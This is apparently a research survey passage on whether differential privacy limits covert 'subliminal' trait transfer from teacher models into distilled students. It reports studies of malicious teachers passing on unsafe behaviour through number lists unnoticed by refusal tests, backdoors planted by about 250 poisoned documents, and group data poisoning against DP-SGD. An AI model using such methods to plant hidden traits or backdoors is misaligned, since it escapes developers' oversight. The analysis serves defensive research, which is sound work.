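Group privacy gives only an upper limit, and actual transfer might not depend on the number of examples at all. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They prompted each teacher model to love one of 16 animals, trained students on varying amounts of the number lists it generated, and compared each student with a matched control. A trait stood out if the student's gain over its control was larger for the teacher's animal than for any other animal on a fixed list. With 1,000 lists, 2 of the 16 animals stood out; with 40,000, 14 did. For plants, the count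 rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 lists to 11 with 100,000.

Students trained on small datasets often acquired a related preference instead of the teacher's own. Students of teachers that preferred big cats other than lions tended to favour lions, and students of teachers that preferred dolphins favoured whales. A developer who tests a student trained on a small sample of the data may therefore find no trait, or the wrong one.

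A more worrying trait also grew with the size of the dataset. Dong and colleagues gave a teacher a system prompt that made it malicious, trained students on its number lists and tested them on 300 prompts. Language models acting as judges rated 10.7% of the answers unsafe after training on 10,000 lists, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, against 2.0% for the control. Human annotators rated slightly more answers unsafe, from 11.7% to 38.0%, against 3.3% for the control. The students were hardly any more or less likely to begin with a refusal when asked for something harmful, so a test of refusals alone would have missed the shift.

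Larger datasets usually also mean longer training, so the researchers separated the two. In one set of runs, every student took 18,750 training steps and saw about 300,000 examples, counting repeats. Only the number of different lists varied:

| Different lists | Passes through the data | Improvement on the number task | Score for the hidden trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 1.09 | 6.7 |
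| 60,000 | 5 | 1.17 | 7.4 |

The trait more than tripled while performance on the number task improved only slightly. Dong and colleagues suggest that a student trained on few lists can fit the numbers with weights that are only weakly aligned with the trait, while a greater variety of lists steers training toward weights that express it.

The signal was also spread within each list. The researchers excluded from training the first token where the teacher's reply differed from the base model's. This removed less than 6% of the tokens, and the score at 60,000 lists fell only from 8.5 to 7.1. The score still rose steeply with the number of lists, from 1.1 at 10,000 to 7.1 at 60,000.

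Transfer does not always grow with the number of examples. When the teachers wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead of number lists, average transfer was 2.58 with 1,000 solutions and 2.57 with 4,000, though this is a narrow range of dataset sizes. With general instructions and answers, it rose from 2.38 to 3.27 over the same range.

None of these runs used differential privacy, but we can calculate the guarantee DP-SGD would have given the fixed-step runs. At a constant batch size, each list enters fewer batches as the dataset grows. By the central limit formula, the μ for a single list would have been six times smaller with 60,000 lists than with 10,000, which is a stronger guarantee. Yet in the actual runs, which had no added noise, the larger dataset transferred more than three times as much of the trait.

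For the replacement of the whole dataset, the number of examples N cancels. The sampling probability is L/N, where L is the expected batch size, so N times the μ for one example is

N · (L/N) · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = L · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

With L = 16, T = 18,750 and σ = 1, this comes to about 2,900 before doubling for replacement. To keep a trait under 30% when the control shows it 3% of the time, the value would have to be at most 1.36. Collecting more data without training for longer improves the guarantee for each example but does not change the limit on a shared trait.

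### Inferring properties of the data from a model

The same gap appears in privacy attacks on trained models. In distribution inference, also called property inference, an observer examines a model to learn something about its training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A trainer picks one of two known distributions at random, draws a dataset from it, trains a model on that dataset and gives the model to the observer, who guesses which distribution the trainer used. The observer's advantage is how often they name a distribution when it is the right one, minus how often they name it when it is not.

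Their shorter paper, *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), reports attacks on models that predict income from US census records. In the strongest attack, the observer trains many models on each kind of data, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. This attack was right 99.0% of the time when the choice was between training data with no white people and data that was 87% white. When the choice was between 38% and 65% women, the best attack was right only 62.7% of the time. An earlier study had reported 97% for the same proportions of women, but Suri and Evans ensured that the observer and the trainer shared no records and that the datasets did not differ in other ways. They could also tell apart models trained on citation networks whose average number of links per paper differed by one.

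According to Suri and Evans, differential privacy does not prevent these attacks because it hides what individual records contribute, while the observer wants to learn about the distribution that the records come from. Most differentially private methods are designed to keep such aggregate information as accurate as possible. Earlier researchers tried differential privacy as a defence and found that it failed.

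The game closely resembles the comparison between a student and its matched control. The two distributions are the outputs of the teacher with the trait and of the control teacher. But a successful attack does not show that a trait has transferred, because an observer who inspects the weights might recognise that the data came from a cat-loving teacher even if the student never mentions cats.

Conversely, a defence that limited every possible observer's advantage would also limit every trait. Suppose an observer asks the model for its favourite animal and guesses that its teacher loved cats whenever the answer is "cat". If students of the cat-loving teacher answer "cat" with probability p and controls with probability q, the observer's advantage is p − q. Limiting that advantage therefore limits how much more often the students answer "cat" than the controls do. Researchers have developed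 several guarantees for properties of whole datasets with such observers in mind.

### Attribute privacy

Ordinary differential privacy protects individual records, which are the rows of a table. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) defines protection for a whole column, which holds one attribute across all records. One version hides a fact about the column in the actual dataset, such as whether the average income is above $50,000. Another hides a parameter of the process that produced the column, such as whether a chemist adds a compound to each trial with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Both use the Pufferfish framework, in which the data owner lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that must be hard to tell apart, and the distributions the data might come from.

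For the first version, the main mechanism adds Gaussian noise to a result calculated from the data. Let Δ be the largest difference that the secret can make to the expected result, and let V be the smallest variance that the result has anyway once the secret is fixed. The noise then needs a variance of

(cΔ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

If this is zero or less, no noise is needed. The amount of noise depends on how much the secret affects the result, not on how many records would have to change. A limit on a shared trait needs this property, since group privacy fails because of the number of records.

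The assumptions are much stronger than those of differential privacy, which has to hold for any data. The records must be independent draws from one distribution. For each value of the secret, the result must follow a normal distribution, and the variance must be the same for all values. Zhang and colleagues also allow approximately normal results, but the guarantee is then weaker. Their mechanism for hiding a parameter also requires a known model of how the columns' parameters depend on each other.

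Number lists may well be independent draws, but they have no column for the teacher's favourite animal. A developer could add a column that records whether the teacher had the trait, but only if someone had already thought of that trait, and the developer would need to know how it changes the lists to calculate Δ.

### Distribution privacy

Chen and Ohrimenko (2023) do without columns in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*. They take a definition that Kawamoto and Murakami had proposed for single records and apply it to whole datasets. The data owner lists pairs of distributions that a dataset might come from. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-distribution privacy if, for every listed pair θ and θ′ and every set S of results,

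Pr[M(data) ∈ S | θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(data) ∈ S | θ′] + δ.

The probabilities now cover both the random draw of the dataset and the randomness of M. If θ is the distribution of data from the teacher with the trait and θ′ is the distribution of data from the control teacher, the definition directly gives p ≤ e^ε · q + δ for the student and its matched control. The number of examples doesn't appear in this bound. As a definition, this is very close to what a limit on covert trait transfer requires.

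Satisfying it is harder. The simplest mechanism Chen and Ohrimenko propose assumes that the results have the same shape under both distributions and differ only in their mean. It adds normal noise with a standard deviation of cΔ/ε, where c is as before and Δ is the distance between the two means. In the invented odd-number example, the means are 55% and 50%, so at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise has a standard deviation of about 48 percentage points. The ordinary Gaussian mechanism would need 970 points to hide the replacement of every list. Variants add noise only along the direction in which the means differ, or add less where the data already vary enough.

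When the two distributions of results differ in shape, another mechanism uses the greatest distance any probability has to move to turn one into the other. This works for any listed pair with a finite distance, but finding the distance often takes too much computation. A few rare outliers can also make the distance very large, so Chen and Ohrimenko let the owner ignore a small part of the probability and count it toward δ.

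They tested the simpler approach on census data by publishing five statistics about 100 people, such as their average age and the number of women, while trying to hide whether 45% or 55% of them earned more than $50,000. At ε = 1, the average error was 35 for the basic mechanism, 13 for the best variant and 1,540 for group privacy. Even 35 is a large error for an average age or a count out of 100. Without any noise, an observer guessed the proportion correctly 75% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the mechanisms reduced this to nearly 50%, which is close to chance.

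Five statistics are much easier to model than a training run. To model a training run, a developer would have to know how the gradients or final weights are distributed under both teachers, in as many dimensions as the student has trainable weights. For the census test, Chen and Ohrimenko estimated the distributions from 1,000 samples and assumed they were normal. They acknowledge that such modelling may be difficult in practice.

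The definition compares two teachers and, by post-processing, covers every behaviour in which their students could differ, so nobody has to name a trait. But the developer has to know what the control teacher would have written, and a developer who could get enough data from a teacher without the trait could usually just train on that data. An older or weaker model could serve as the control, but the guarantee would then also hide any useful skills that the newer teacher has and the control lacks.

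Guessing which pair to list is risky too. A developer might notice that a student trained on a small sample likes lions, and list a lion-loving teacher and a neutral one. If the real teacher loves tigers, as could easily happen in the experiments of Dong and colleagues, the guarantee does not apply to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports similar confusion among 30 colours, where students picked up clusters of similar traits and a student's preference for another colour could rise more than its preference for the teacher's own.

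The cautious choice would be to list every possible pair of distributions. That includes distributions that always produce one particular dataset, so the procedure would have to make any two datasets hard to tell apart. This is the same as group privacy for the whole dataset, and the student would again learn nothing from the data. A useful guarantee needs a shorter list, and the developer has to justify leaving pairs out based on knowledge of what teachers can be like.

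### Feature differential privacy

Mahloujifar and colleagues instead protect part of each example and let the rest leak. In their example, a model generates pictures of cars but must not reproduce real licence plates. The developer chooses a function that extracts the public part of an example, here the picture with the plate blurred. Two datasets count as neighbours if they differ in one example and the public part of that example is the same in both. The guarantee has the usual form but applies only to such neighbours.

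The training method splits the loss into a public part, which depends only on the public features, and a private remainder. It adds only enough noise to hide the remainder's gradient, which is often smaller than the full gradient and so needs less noise. The two gradients must come from separately drawn batches, because if they shared a batch, the public gradient could reveal which examples were in it, and random sampling would no longer strengthen the guarantee. In a test on pictures of animal faces at ε = 8, with blurred versions as the public features, the standard measure of image error fell from 286.7 under ordinary differential privacy to 101.9.

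This fits distillation well in one respect. A developer can declare the prompts public and the replies private. A student and its matched control are trained on the same prompts and differ only in the replies they are trained on, so nobody has to name a trait or describe a control teacher. For mathematics problems, the developer could also declare the final answers public and keep only the wording of the solutions private. The student could then learn the answers without noise, but it would have no protection against a trait that affects which answers the teacher gives.

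However, feature differential privacy still protects one example at a time, and Mahloujifar and colleagues distinguish it from attribute and distribution privacy for this reason. If the teacher's trait affects the private part of 10,000 replies, the student's training data differs from its control's by 10,000 replacements, and keeping the trait under 30% in the worked example again requires an ε of about 0.00023.

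## What do clipping and noise do to the trait's signal during training?

Group privacy gives almost no protection when all 10,000 replies change, but DP-SGD might still weaken a trait in practice. The formal limit has to hold for the worst possible pair of datasets. A real trait pushes the weights in a particular direction with a particular strength, so we can compare that push with the noise.

### One direction carries most of the trait

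The comparison is simplest if acquiring the trait amounts to moving in a single direction, which Blank and colleagues find it mostly does. They identified a steering vector in the teacher's activations, which is a fixed vector that researchers can add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed it by averaging the teacher's activations on number prompts under the trait-inducing system prompt and subtracting the average under a neutral one. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning produced in its activations.

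During training, the student's vector turned steadily toward the teacher's. When the student learned from a neutral teacher's lists instead, the cosine between the two vectors stayed at about 0.1. Adding the student's vector to the base model produced the trait without fine-tuning. Undoing only the student's change along this direction removed more than half of the trait. With a teacher fine-tuned to love cats, the same operation removed over 80%.

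The teacher's vector also helps the base model predict the teacher's number lists. The base model predicts them better with the cat prompt than without it, and adding the vector at a single token position closed about 32% of that gap.

Studies of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) find a similar pattern in the weights. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small correction, called an adapter, to each weight matrix. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest direction of each adapter and recovered most of the trait when the rank was below 64. Feng and colleagues did the same to a rank-8 student that named owls 100% of the time, and it still named them 99% of the time.

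Hadley and Gultepe dispute this account for prompted teachers. They found that students of steered teachers reproduced the steering vector closely, while students of prompted teachers hardly did. The disagreement may be partly a matter of definition, because they built their vectors from requests such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the system prompt's effect on number prompts. A single direction is harder to reconcile with Hadley and Gultepe's other finding, that a steering vector trained directly on the prompted teachers' lists did not reliably transfer the preference.

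Blank and colleagues found that preferences for some animals, including rabbits and frogs, did not transfer, and that those animals' vectors could not steer the base model either. Feng and colleagues later transferred both the rabbit and frog preferences strongly in the same base model, using rank-1 adapters and higher learning rates. Treating a trait as a single direction is therefore an approximation, though a reasonable one for estimating the effect of noise.

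### The ratio of signal to noise

The teacher's vector is a direction in the model's activations, but DP-SGD adds noise to gradients of the weights. To connect the two, let f be the average component of the activations along the teacher's vector, and let u be the unit vector along the gradient of f with respect to the weights. For small changes in the weights, f depends only on how far the weights move along u, and movement in that direction strengthens the trait.

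Let B be the batch size and C the clipping norm. Write a for the average push of a clipped gradient along u, as a fraction of C. If a = 0.01, the average example pushes the weights toward the trait with 1% of its permitted length. In T steps:

- The B examples in a batch contribute aBC to the sum at each step, so the signal adds up to TaBC.
- The noise is equally large in every direction, so along u it has a standard deviation of σC at each step. Independent noise adds up more slowly than a steady push, and after T steps its standard deviation is σC√T.

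The learning rate and the division by batch size multiply both quantities equally, so they cancel. The ratio of signal to noise is

R = TaBC / (σC√T) = aB√T/σ.

Feng and colleagues used batches of 66 and trained for three passes through 10,000 lists, or about 450 steps. With σ = 1 and a = 0.01, the trait would have moved the summed gradients by about 297C, against typical noise of 21C, so R is about 14. The noise would equal the signal only if a were about 0.0007.

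This run would still have a strong privacy guarantee for each list, even though all the lists together could transfer the trait clearly. A list enters about three batches, so it contributes at most about 3C in total, well below the noise of 21C. The central limit formula gives μ ≈ 0.18, equivalent to ε ≈ 0.66 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That is probably somewhat too low, because there is little noise and each list takes part in few steps. Rényi accounting gives a valid upper limit of ε = 1.23, which would still be strong protection, and a numerical accountant would probably give a value between the two.

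The table repeats the calculation at higher noise levels. Its values of a, 0.01 for the trait and 0.1 for some useful skill, are invented. The second-to-last column gives μ for replacing one list, using the central limit formula, and the last column gives μ for replacing all 10,000.

| σ | Trait's ratio | Skill's ratio | μ, one list replaced | μ, all lists replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 140 | 0.37 | 2,800 |
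| 14 | 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 200 |
| 140 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 2,060 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 1.36 |

At σ = 14, the noise is as large as the trait's signal, while the skill's signal is still well above the noise. If real traits have much weaker signals than real skills, DP-SGD could hide a trait without hiding the skill, even at a noise level where the formal limit for the whole dataset rules nothing out. If a trait's signal is as strong as the skill's, any noise that hides the trait will also hide the skill.

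The trait can remain even when the ratio R is 1, because the noise averages to zero and so, at a given learning rate, doesn't change the average movement toward the trait. About 84% of students would still end up on the trait's side of their starting point, compared with half of students that had no push toward it. Heavy noise would also disturb the model in millions of other directions, so the developer would have to lower the learning rate or stop sooner. Either change would reduce movement toward both the trait and the skill.

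### What the estimate assumes

The most important unknown is a, which someone would have to measure. It should be the value for the trait teacher's lists minus the value for the control's, since training on any number lists may cause some movement along u. Blank and colleagues found that, compared with gradients on neutral lists, gradients on the cat teacher's lists had a small, consistent component along that teacher's vector. But these were unclipped gradients with respect to activations, so they can't be converted directly into a.

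Kitkana and Arora's toy digit experiment allows a rough estimate of a and R. The average cosine between its training and task gradients was 0.0075. If that cosine also held for batches of number lists, and all the clipped gradients in a batch had full length and pointed the same way, a would be 0.0075 and R would be 10.5 at σ = 1. If the gradients within a batch were almost unrelated, their sum would be about 8 times as long as a single gradient instead of 66 times, so a would be about 0.0009 and R about 1.3. The experiment used a very different network, so these estimates mainly show why a measurement is needed.

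The formula also relies on the push toward the trait staying constant, but gradients shrink as the student fits its data, and the alignment in Kitkana and Arora's experiment had the right sign on only 78% of steps. The accumulated noise also stops growing with √T once the student settles near a solution. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (Sander, Sylvestre and Durmus, 2024) shows that in linear regression, added noise leaves the weights scattered around the best solution, most widely in the directions that the data constrain least. If number lists constrain the trait's direction only weakly, noise would blur the trait more than it blurs the number task.

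The formula for *R* does not include dataset size, but Dong and colleagues found that more distinct lists increased transfer at a fixed number of steps. For the formula to fit their result, *a* must grow with the variety of the data.

Clipping alone may do little to weaken the trait's signal. It keeps each gradient's direction, so it weakens a trait relative to a skill only if the trait's signal is concentrated in lists with unusually large gradients. When every list carries a little of the signal, clipping mostly rescales all the gradients, and a higher learning rate can make up for that.

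The choice of optimiser could matter more. Most of these experiments used Adam or a variant, which gives each weight its own step size, smaller for weights with large gradients. Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights, did not transfer the trait even when it reached a similar training loss. They traced the failure to a small share of adapter weights with very large gradients, which dominated each update. When they froze these weights and gave the others a common step size, the trait transferred.

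DP-SGD's noise could partly undo Adam's advantage over SGD. A rank-8 adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 20 million trainable weights. Even if all 66 clipped gradients had the maximum length, C, and pointed the same way, their sum would typically be about 0.015C in each coordinate. At σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of C. The typical gradient size would therefore be almost the same for nearly every weight, and Adam would give the weights nearly equal steps, much as SGD does. If transfer depends on Adam, as Blank and colleagues believe, the noise might weaken transfer in a way that R does not include.

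### The noise needed to hide the whole dataset

The last row of the table shows how much noise a formal limit would require. In the earlier example, keeping a trait below 30% when the control shows it 3% of the time required μ = 1.36 for the replacement of every reply. Suppose that the student and its control go through the same prompts in the same fixed batches. Replacing all the replies in a batch can change the sum of its clipped gradients by at most 2BC, if every gradient reverses direction at full length. Each step then has μ = 2B/σ, and T steps together have μ = 2B√T/σ. Random batches would not help, because every batch differs between the two runs, whichever examples it contains. Solving for the noise gives

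σ = 2 × 66 × √450 / 1.36 ≈ 2,060.

This calculation holds even if the gradients change during training and each one depends on all the earlier noise, because the rule for combining Gaussian guarantees allows for that.

The same noise also limits everything else the student could learn from the teacher. No clipped gradient is longer than C, so a cannot exceed 1 in any direction. At σ = 2,060, the ratio aB√T/σ is at most 0.68, whether the direction corresponds to loving cats, continuing number lists or solving equations. To reach 0.68, all 66 gradients would have to have length C and point in the same direction on all 450 steps. A skill with a = 0.1 would have a ratio of only 0.07.

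Even if one dataset contained correct solutions to mathematics problems and the other contained gibberish, the resulting students could differ by at most about 50 percentage points on any test, and in a realistic run the difference would be far smaller. A developer could keep the skill by adding noise only along the trait's direction, but this requires knowing the direction, and anyone who knows it can remove that part of each update instead.

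### Regularisation can strengthen transfer

Using the ratio assumes that noise only masks the trait's signal. But noise and clipping also change which solution training finds, and this could favour the trait. Feng and colleagues studied regularisation, meaning methods that limit how freely a model fits its training data. In their experiments, it usually amplified side effects such as covert traits, though developers might expect it to suppress them.

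Among students trained on 25,800 lists, one with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while one trained with full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, did so 3% of the time. The researchers found that transfer fell steadily as adapter rank increased from 1 to 256, for cats as well as for owls, dogs and dolphins.

They then tested whether other forms of regularisation had the same effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student named cats 0% of the time. Adding a penalty that shrinks every adapter weight in proportion to its size (L2) raised this to 78%, and a penalty that sets small weights to zero (L1) raised it to 80%. A rank-8 student without a penalty reached 62%. The L2 penalty also concentrated the rank-128 student's change, with 87% of its squared length in a single direction.

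Training on more varied data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different lists, students of every rank acquired the preference strongly, as did a fully fine-tuned student. In a separate experiment with owls, full fine-tuning on a million lists produced a rate of 86%. Repeating lists was less effective than adding new ones. After 40 passes through the same 10,000 lists, the high-rank students showed less of the trait than students that had made two passes through 25,800.

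Plain SGD also transferred the trait when the training data was varied enough. Feng and colleagues trained rank-8 students for 4,500 steps on either 100,000 different lists or 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. SGD transferred the cat preference only from the 100,000 different lists, although a version of Adam transferred it from the repeated lists. SGD needed a learning rate of 3, compared with 0.0002 for Adam. The finding that SGD fails may therefore apply only to small datasets or to learning rates that are too low.

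Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple change to the model. A student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists one by one, and the high-rank students did reproduce theirs within a few passes. Regularisation makes memorising harder and favours a single change that explains all the lists, such as a shift toward the teacher's preference.

The pattern has exceptions. A hidden rule for answering in French transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, and letter-counting transferred about equally at all ranks from 1 to 128. Both traits seem to need more than one direction, so very strong regularisation may leave the student unable to represent them. When teachers with hidden preferences answered ordinary instructions instead of continuing number lists, penalties strengthened transfer for high-rank adapters but only slightly for full fine-tuning. *On Mitigation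 of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL-divergence penalty, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's, reduced transfer.

### Is transfer an artefact of adapters?

Similar experiments had led Nief and colleagues to a different conclusion. With 10,000 lists per dataset, transfer first rose with LoRA rank and then fell. Their cat students reached 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the base model. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer, so they called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA.

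They had used the same learning rate for every rank. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the same rise and fall, but the rise disappeared when they tuned the learning rate for each rank. Low-rank adapters need larger learning rates, so training at the shared rate had barely changed them. Together with the transfer under full fine-tuning on large datasets, this is strong evidence that adapters promote the effect but aren't necessary for it.

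The new result also depends on tuning. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer, while a developer would normally choose the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data. When they used that criterion, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. Depending on the trait, a developer might therefore see much less transfer than in the headline figures.

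Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often disappeared when the system prompt during testing differed from the one during training. For example, rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the training prompt and 12.9% under an empty one, close to the base rate of 8.9%. A test of whether DP-SGD reduces transfer could therefore easily miss the trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one used in training.

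### Could DP-SGD strengthen transfer?

DP-SGD makes memorising individual examples harder, as do the regularisers that Feng and colleagues tested. In the run with σ = 1, if students whose data lack a certain list reproduce its continuation 1% of the time, then by the central limit formula, students whose data include the list could do so at most about 2.5% of the time. If memorising competes with acquiring the trait, a strong guarantee for each list might make the student more likely to acquire the trait.

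*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that low-rank adapters protected individual examples better than high-rank adapters or full fine-tuning. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) offers an explanation. When one of the adapter's two matrices stays fixed at random values, training behaves as if random noise had been added to the gradients, with more noise at lower ranks. Feng and colleagues found the most transfer of simple preferences at these same low ranks. Better protection for individual examples can therefore coincide with more transfer of a shared trait, although low rank also restricts the possible weight updates in ways that noise does not.

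Noise can favour simple solutions even without an adapter. Ordinary SGD is already somewhat random because each batch is a different sample of the data, and this randomness tends to steer training toward particular solutions, an effect called implicit bias. Sander and colleagues studied this effect with added Gaussian noise but no clipping. In a simple network that multiplies pairs of weights, SGD favours sparse solutions, in which few inputs matter, and the added noise could strengthen this bias. If a trait is also a simple solution, noise might favour it for a similar reason.

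The analogy has limits. The effect in Sander and colleagues' network comes from the way its weights multiply each other, and linear regression does not show the same shift toward sparse solutions. In their image classification experiments, small batches worked better than large ones at the same effective noise level, but DP-SGD usually relies on large batches. DP-SGD's noise also pushes the weights away from their starting point in every direction, unlike a weight penalty, which pulls them back toward that point and can concentrate the change in one direction.

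Hadley and Gultepe did increase transfer, by factors of 1.9 and 1.3, when they added noise to both models' weights. But they added it once, before the teacher wrote any lists, and gave the student the same noisy weights. The noise therefore became part of the accidental structure the two models share, which helps the student pick up the teacher's signal.

DP-SGD adds new noise at each training step, only to the student and after the teacher has written its data, so the noise gradually makes the two models less alike. This should weaken transfer to the extent that transfer depends on shared weights. Hadley and Gultepe suggest testing different noise in the two models, which would be closer to DP-SGD, but they did not run that test.

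### An experiment that would tell

Apparently, no published experiment has trained a student with DP-SGD on data from a teacher with a covert trait. A useful first one could repeat the cat experiment with 10,000 lists, a neutral control teacher, and both low-rank and rank-256 students. It would test whether DP-SGD weakens transfer in the low-rank students, which normally acquire the preference, and whether it strengthens transfer in the rank-256 students, which barely acquire it from this much data.

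Each kind of student would need to be trained in four ways: ordinarily, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both. The noise should range from well below σ = 1 to about 100, because no one yet knows the value of a. The derivation is simplest if one of the adapter's two matrices is frozen and the other is trained with DP-SGD, a method that *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) describes. The change in the model's weights is then proportional to the trained matrix, and noise in one matrix never multiplies noise in the other. The researchers would first have to check that such an adapter transfers the trait when trained without noise.

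They should tune the learning rate separately for each version, since using a shared rate made the earlier comparison of ranks misleading. They should also compare students that predict unseen number lists equally well. Otherwise, a drop in the trait might only mean that the noisy student had learned less of everything. They would need several datasets from each teacher, because Nief and colleagues found that transfer varied more between datasets than between training runs on the same dataset.

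The researchers could measure a directly during training by projecting each clipped gradient onto u for both teachers' lists. By the formula, the noise should match the trait's signal at σ ≈ 1,400a. If the low-rank students lose the preference near that point while still predicting number lists well, DP-SGD would have a practical benefit beyond its formal guarantee. But if moderate noise or clipping makes the rank-256 students start naming cats, using DP-SGD as a defence could make covert transfer worse.

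## What if the suspect teacher supplies only part of the data?

Developers often combine training data from several sources, so a suspect teacher may have written only some of it. A guarantee for single examples is most likely to limit trait transfer in this case, because fewer examples differ between the datasets being compared. The baseline can be a student trained on the same data without the suspect examples, so the comparison no longer needs a control teacher. Because this comparison removes examples instead of replacing them, the usual ε for DP-SGD applies without being doubled.

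### How many suspect examples the limit covers

Suppose again that students show a trait 3% of the time without the suspect examples, and that the developer wants to keep that rate under 30%. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the μ for all the suspect examples together can be at most 1.36. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that limit allows about 40 suspect examples if the per-example ε is 0.1, nine if it is 0.5, five if it is 1, and one if it is 3. At ε = 8, a single example could push the rate above 30%.

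A developer who knows roughly how much of the data is suspect can choose the noise accordingly. Let f be the suspect share, B the expected batch size, T the number of steps and σ the noise scale. An average batch contains fB suspect examples, which can move the sum of clipped gradients by at most fB times the clipping norm. When σ is well above 1, the suspect examples together have

μ ≈ fB√T/σ.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that this kind of approximation is close when σ is large compared with the sampling probability. The table applies the central limit formula to the earlier run with 10,000 lists, batches of 66 and 450 steps. It shows the noise needed to keep μ at 1.36 and the resulting signal-to-noise ratio for a skill that every list teaches. As before, the skill's average push, a, is 0.1, an invented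 value.

| Suspect lists | Noise scale σ | Skill's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 110 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 103 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 1,030 | 0.14 |

The noise required in the last row is half that calculated earlier for the whole dataset, because the lists are left out instead of replaced. With 100 suspect lists, the limit holds and the skill's signal is still 14 times the noise. This is much better than any single-teacher result. However, σ = 10 gives an ε of about 0.04 for each list, far below the values of 1 to 8 that developers commonly report.

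The skill's ratio is aB√T/σ, and dividing it by μ gives a/f, which does not depend on the batch size, the number of steps or the noise. At a given level of protection, a student can therefore learn a skill well only if the suspect share f is much smaller than the skill's average push a.

The size of the smallest group that can do damage is therefore important. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents can give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The number was the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model trained on over 20 times as much data.

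The guarantee is more useful when the number of bad documents is fixed, because their share shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose a developer trains with σ = 1 for 100,000 steps and the model sees each document about once. By the central limit formula, 250 documents then have a combined μ of about 1.0, so they could raise the probability of a behaviour from 0.01% to at most about 0.4%. The formula is unreliable for one document seen once. It should work better for 250 documents spread over many batches, but a numerical accountant would have to confirm the figure.

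A teacher's influence is harder to limit with differential privacy when the teacher supplies a fixed share of the data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a form of covert transfer that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. If the share and the number of passes through the data stay constant, doubling the dataset doubles the number of training steps, and μ grows by a factor of √2.

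### A coordinated group against DP-SGD

Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out The Noise*, measured how DP-SGD affects a group's ability to influence a model by changing its data together. They had in mind users or workers trying to influence a company's model, but the mathematics is the same for a malicious group. Each member adds a small signal to its examples and gives them a label the group has chosen. The group's success is how often the trained model assigns that label to test examples with the same signal.

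They ran the experiment on three datasets:

- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the signal was a patch of 2 × 2 pixels in the top left corner, and the chosen label was 8.
- On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the group changed every second pixel in every second row by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, and chose the label "ship".
- On records from a bank's marketing campaign, the group added 50 to one feature and chose the label 0.

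The researchers varied the group's share of the data to find the smallest share that brought its success close to 100%. This share rose as ε fell on all three datasets, and on the image datasets it did so at each of three clipping norms. At a fixed clipping norm, only the noise changed, so noise explains the trend. The effect of clipping alone is unclear because the only runs without noise also had no clipping.

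The protection lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85% with ordinary training to 72% at ε = 14.38 and 46% at ε = 0.98, all at the clipping norm that worked best. Some of the group's difficulty may have arisen because the model learned less of everything.

For a group of 500 images, or one per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, group privacy at ε = 0.98 gives kε = 490, a bound too weak to rule out any effect. Any protection the researchers observed against groups this large did not come from the guarantee.

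They also proved a theorem, which is easy to mistake for a safety guarantee. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θ* the weights the group wants, and θ_T the weights after T steps. The theorem defines success as −‖θ_T − θ*‖, so it is highest, at zero, when the group gets exactly the model it wants. With high probability,

success ≥ −(1 − ηb)^T ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ − σCF.

Here η is the learning rate, b grows with the group's share and the clipping norm C, and F is a positive factor that grows with the square root of the number of weights. More noise lowers the right-hand side, which is the least the group can achieve, but the group could still achieve more. A safety guarantee would need an upper bound on success. The theorem also assumes a very capable group that sees the model at every step and can always supply data that pushes the weights straight toward θ*.

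Solanki and colleagues also ran a standard attack that guesses whether a given image was in the training data. It scored 82% on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, where chance is 50%. When a group controlled 1% of the data, the score fell to 50% even without differential privacy. They suspect that the planted signal makes the model less confident in general. An audit of single examples could therefore make a model look private even though a group has influenced it.

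### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoned data

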